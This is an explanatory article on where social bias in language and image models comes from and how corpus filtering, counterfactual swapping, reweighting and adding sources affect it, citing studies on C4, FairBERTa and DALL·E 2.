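Dodge and colleagues found an imbalance in C4 that matched a model's answers. They tested UnifiedQA, a question-answering model based on T5, which Google had pretrained on C4. Each of their 294,000 questions compared people from two of 15 ethnic groups and gave no information that could determine the answer. One described an Arab woman and a Jewish woman taking classes together and asked which was a bad driver. Its answers favoured Jewish people 67.1% of the time, the highest rate of any group, and Arabs 37.0% of the time, the second lowest.

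The researchers then counted positive and negative words in C4 paragraphs that mention either group. In paragraphs containing "Jewish", 73.2% of these words were positive, compared with 65.7% in paragraphs containing "Arab". Many of the paragraphs may be accurate news reports about wars, and a filter for offensive text should not remove such reports.

Dodge and colleagues stress that they have not shown a causal link. They compared only two groups in the corpus, chosen partly because the model's answers about them were far apart. The size of the gap also depends on which words count as positive or negative. With two other word lists, the gap was 1.4 and 2.0 percentage points instead of 7.5.

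Experiments that change the text and retrain the model provide better evidence. *Pythia* (2023) repeated the last 7% of pretraining for four models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, after changing the masculine pronouns in that part of the text to feminine ones. On WinoBias, a test that pairs pronouns with occupations, all four models chose the stereotyped pronoun less often, and the largest began to prefer the opposite one. This change was much stronger than balancing the corpus would be, since it left almost no masculine pronouns in that part of the text.

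In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) made a narrower change, swapping stereotyped pronouns only in documents that mentioned occupations on which two OLMo 2 models showed bias. Both models showed less bias after retraining on the edited text than after retraining on the original. The researchers conclude that pairing occupations with stereotyped pronouns is one cause of gender bias but not the only one.

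Other studies suggest that bias has further causes. In *Are Models Biased on Text without Gender-related Language?*, Belem, Seshadri and colleagues (2024) tested 28 models on pairs of sentences that differ only in a pronoun and otherwise contain no words strongly linked to either gender, such as "We appreciate that he's here" and "We appreciate that she's here". They counted a model as neutral on a pair if it assigned neither sentence more than 1.65 times the probability of the other. The models were neutral on only 9% to 41% of pairs.

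This doesn't rule out the corpus as the cause, because the researchers' measure of gender links corrects for how common each pronoun is. If a corpus contains three uses of "he" for every "she", a word with no link to either will still appear near "he" three times as often as near "she". A model that copies those proportions should therefore give "he" a higher probability in such sentences.

The training method also affects bias. *Seq vs Seq* (2025) compares models trained on the same text either to fill in missing words or to predict the next word. The models trained to fill in missing words chose gender-neutral pronouns much more often.

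### What deleting toxic sentences did to bias

Trhlik and colleagues found that removing abusive text can reduce bias, which suggests that bias doesn't come only from the proportions of different harmless sentences. Their small model, LTG-Baseline, is related to Google's BERT and learns by filling in missing words. It was trained on speech transcripts, children's books, subtitles and encyclopedia articles. Each training run took about 30 hours of processor time, compared with more than 500 for BERT.

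They averaged two measures of bias. CrowS-Pairs measures how often a model prefers the more stereotyped of two similar sentences. StereoSet compares stereotyped, counter-stereotyped and unrelated completions of a text. On both, a score of 50 means no overall preference for stereotypes.

| Change to the corpus | Measured bias | Language scores |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the 3.39% of sentences labelled toxic or hateful | Clearly lower | Slightly lower |
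| Delete as many harmless sentences | Not lowered as much | Slightly lower |
| Have Llama 3.3 rewrite the toxic sentences | Only a little lower | Slightly higher |

The second row matters because better language models also tend to score as more biased. Across nine small models, the correlation between performance and bias score was 0.83. A filter could therefore appear to reduce bias just by making a model worse, but here the two deletions reduced performance by the same amount.

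Rewriting may have produced a weak result because the researchers told Llama to remove the toxicity without changing the meaning. Llama may therefore have kept the prejudice, as the HSPD rewriting pipeline did in at least one published sample. The researchers suggest another explanation, that Llama added its own style and biases to the corpus.

This is good evidence that open abuse contributes to bias, but the size of the effect is uncertain. The researchers show the changes in bias only in graphs, and they report repeat runs only for a different experiment. Their corpus was also about three times as toxic as their reconstruction of BERT's, so deletion might reduce bias less in cleaner text. Deletion may also have worked partly by changing the mix of words that appear near mentions of Black people or women, if toxic sentences mention those groups unusually often.

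### Swapping group terms

A developer can correct proportions directly by adding a copy of each sentence with the group reversed. *Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing* (2018) calls this counterfactual data augmentation. A program looks up words in a list of pairs, such as "he" and "she" or "actor" and "actress", and swaps them. The 1,000 sentences about nurses become 2,000, with 1,000 for each pronoun. A variant swaps the words in each sentence with probability one half instead of adding a copy, which gives about 500 sentences for each pronoun and keeps the corpus the same size.

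Simple swapping produces some bad text:

- It makes grammatical mistakes, because "her" can correspond to "his" or "him". One tool that Qian, Ross and colleagues (2022), in *Perturbation Augmentation for Fairer NLP*, tested wrote "kiss him friends cheek".
- It creates false statements. *Fairness and Bias in Multimodal AI* (2024) gives the example of a man who has hot flashes because of menopause.
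- It can turn Queen Elizabeth into a king. *It's All in the Name* (2019) describes a rule that prevents this by leaving a pronoun alone if it refers to a named person, but the rule also leaves any imbalance among named people uncorrected.

Swapping gendered words is harder in languages with grammatical gender, because the program has to change every word that agrees with the person. *Reducing Gender Bias in Neural Machine Translation as a Domain Adaptation Problem* (2020) describes this problem and avoids it by swapping words in English and machine-translating the result.

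Despite these errors, swapping reduces measured bias. Trhlik and colleagues added a swapped copy of every sentence with a gendered term, which enlarged their corpus by about 59%. The model trained on this corpus learned some grammar more slowly at first but ended close to its usual performance, with clearly less bias. Duplicating the same number of random sentences lowered bias only slightly. Four runs with different random seeds gave similar results.

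To improve the swaps, Qian and colleagues, most of them at Facebook, paid 524 crowdworkers to rewrite text so that it referred to a person of a different gender, race or age. This produced 98,583 pairs of passages. Four experts checked a sample of 300. The team then trained a model on the pairs and used it to rewrite the training corpus for FairBERTa, a version of the language model RoBERTa.

The table compares the two models at two corpus sizes. Lower scores are better on HolisticBias, which measures how often a model treats descriptions of different groups differently. On CrowS-Pairs, a score of 50 is best.

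| Test | RoBERTa, 160 GB | FairBERTa, 160 GB | RoBERTa, 16 GB | FairBERTa, 16 GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HolisticBias, gender | 40.6 | 35.7 | 36.1 | 19.9 |
| HolisticBias, race | 28.4 | 27.6 | 27.3 | 23.8 |
| HolisticBias, age | 36.4 | 41.7 | 42.9 | 38.9 |
| CrowS-Pairs, gender | 55.0 | 51.5 | 52.3 | 51.9 |
| CrowS-Pairs, race | 53.9 | 57.6 | 55.0 | 55.0 |
| CrowS-Pairs, age | 66.7 | 63.2 | 50.6 | 63.2 |

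FairBERTa did better in eight of the 12 comparisons and worse in three. It did better in all four gender comparisons, but the results for race and age were mixed. FairBERTa's average accuracy on six language tasks was slightly higher at both sizes.

Those tasks, such as judging whether a review is positive, wouldn't reveal whether the model had learned false history. The rewriting program turned a passage about Queen Victoria into one about a "King Victor", who never existed. When Trhlik and colleagues used the same program on their corpus, it changed someone's gender or race in 84.9% of the passages. Bias fell further than with simple swapping, and language scores rose slightly. But changing passages in a web corpus at that rate would falsify many biographies and court records. In a history of lynching, changing the victims' race would remove the reason for the killings.

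One compromise is to swap gendered words only when adapting a model, using a small set of text chosen for the purpose. In *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models*, Parihar, Parde and colleagues (2026) used a larger model to add context to swapped sentences from news commentary, then discarded the sentences that were most ambiguous to the model being corrected. They report that, in tests on five small models, this reduced bias without the loss of language ability that simple swapping often causes.

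Swapping also assumes that equal numbers are the right target. A developer might prefer to match the real workforce, in which most nurses are women. Correcting one imbalance can also create another. *More Women, Same Stereotypes* (2025) examined stories that recent models wrote about people in 106 occupations. Women were the main characters in more than 80% of the stories for 35 occupations, while men exceeded that share for five.

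### Reweighting after filtering

Reweighting changes how much each example counts in training without changing its content. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* describes how the company used it to correct a bias that a filter had worsened. DALL·E 2 generates images from written descriptions, and OpenAI had removed violent and sexual images from its training data. When asked for "a ceo", an earlier model trained on unfiltered images produced more men than women, while a version trained on filtered images produced almost only men.

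OpenAI found that the filters had reduced the frequency of "woman" in the captions by 14% and "man" by 6%. The company suspected that the original images showed women in sexual contexts more often, and that its classifiers might also be biased. If the two words had started out equally common, these losses would have lowered the share of "woman" only from 50% to 47.8%. That drop seems too small to explain the near absence of female executives. The filters may have removed a larger share of the images of women in business clothes, or the model may have exaggerated a small imbalance.

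To correct the data, OpenAI trained a classifier to guess whether an image came from the unfiltered or the filtered set. If p is the probability it gives to the unfiltered set, the image's weight is

p / (1 − p).

Suppose that half of the original images show cats and half show dogs, and that a filter removes 50% of the cats and 75% of the dogs. Dogs then make up a third of the remaining images. A dog image has p = 0.6 and a weight of 1.5, while a cat image has p = 0.43 and a weight of 0.75. Each dog therefore counts twice as much as each cat, which restores the original balance.

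Reweighting does not require anyone to list the groups in advance, but the classifier must be fairly crude, because a very accurate one would learn the filter's own rule. After reweighting, the frequencies of "man" and "woman" were each within about 1% of their original values, and the model's images were much closer to those of the unfiltered model.

Restoring the original data's balance also restores its bias, so the model should still show more male than female executives. OpenAI describes correcting that bias as a separate and harder problem.

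The same calculation could work for text, although none of the text studies described here tested it. A developer could train the classifier on C4 with and without its word-list filter, since both versions are public. Because the filter removed pages marked as AAE far more often than pages marked as White-aligned, the surviving AAE pages would need about 1.6 times as much weight as the surviving White-aligned pages. But reweighting can't restore the listed words, because the filter removed every page that contained them. Heavy weights also make a model rely on a few examples. In the nurse example, each sentence with "he" would have to count nine times as much as each sentence with "she", which would also amplify any peculiarities of the 100 pages with "he".

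A less strict filter avoids some of this damage. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* reports that the company later loosened its filters for sexual images, which gave it more training data and reduced the bias against generating images of women.

Bias in how often a group appears may be easier to correct than bias in what it appears with. *CLIP the Bias* (2024) tested balanced data on models that match images with captions, and found that fine-tuning on it worked well against the first bias but less well against the second. Balancing also tended to improve image classification but could make the models worse at finding the right image or caption.

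### Adding sources

A developer could add text instead of changing or reweighting the existing text. Another 800 sentences about male nurses would balance the example if someone could find them.

The evidence for this approach comes from measuring sources, not from training models on them. Dodge and colleagues counted the positive and negative words near "Jewish" and "Arab" in C4. The share that were positive differed between the two groups by 7.5 percentage points in C4 overall and by 4.5 points in its *New York Times* articles. In Al Jazeera articles, the shares were almost equal, at 42.5% and 42.8%. But both were far below C4's average, so adding many of these articles would associate both groups with more negative words. The Al Jazeera samples were also small, with only about 1,600 positive or negative words near "Jewish", so chance could hide a gap of a few points.

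Closing the gap in C4 would take a lot of text. The corpus has about 1.2 million positive or negative words near "Arab". To raise the positive share from 65.7% to 73.2%, the developer would need to add about 540,000 more such words if 90% of them were positive. The developer would have to select text that positive for its tone, which might mean replacing war reporting with tourist brochures. Dodge and colleagues also warn that choosing sources to control many kinds of bias at once would be very difficult, because a site that improves the balance for one group may worsen it for another.

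### Which biased text a filter can find

A rule can find bias expressed in fixed wording, such as a slur or "all Velmarans are thieves". It will also match text that only quotes those words, so someone still has to check the context.

Detecting other biased sentences takes a human reader or a language model with good instructions. "She is very articulate for a Velmaran" contains no offensive word and has the same grammar as "She is very tall for a jockey". The first sentence is prejudiced because it implies that Velmarans usually speak badly. Polite claims about who is suited to positions of trust need the same kind of review.

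Neither a rule nor a reader checking one text at a time can find bias that lies in what a source leaves out. Suppose that a newspaper gives a suspect's nationality only when the suspect is Velmaran. Each report is accurate, and a reader would have to compare dozens of them to notice the pattern.

A program that counts words across the whole corpus can detect such patterns. For example, it could compare how often "arrested" appears near "Velmaran" and near the names of other nationalities. But a developer has to specify which groups to compare, and word counts don't distinguish prejudice from fact. "She" appears unusually often near both "nurse" and "pregnant", and a developer might want to weaken only the first association. Qian and colleagues weakened every association they could, including harmless ones, because they considered deciding which ones are harmful too subjective to build into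 their method.
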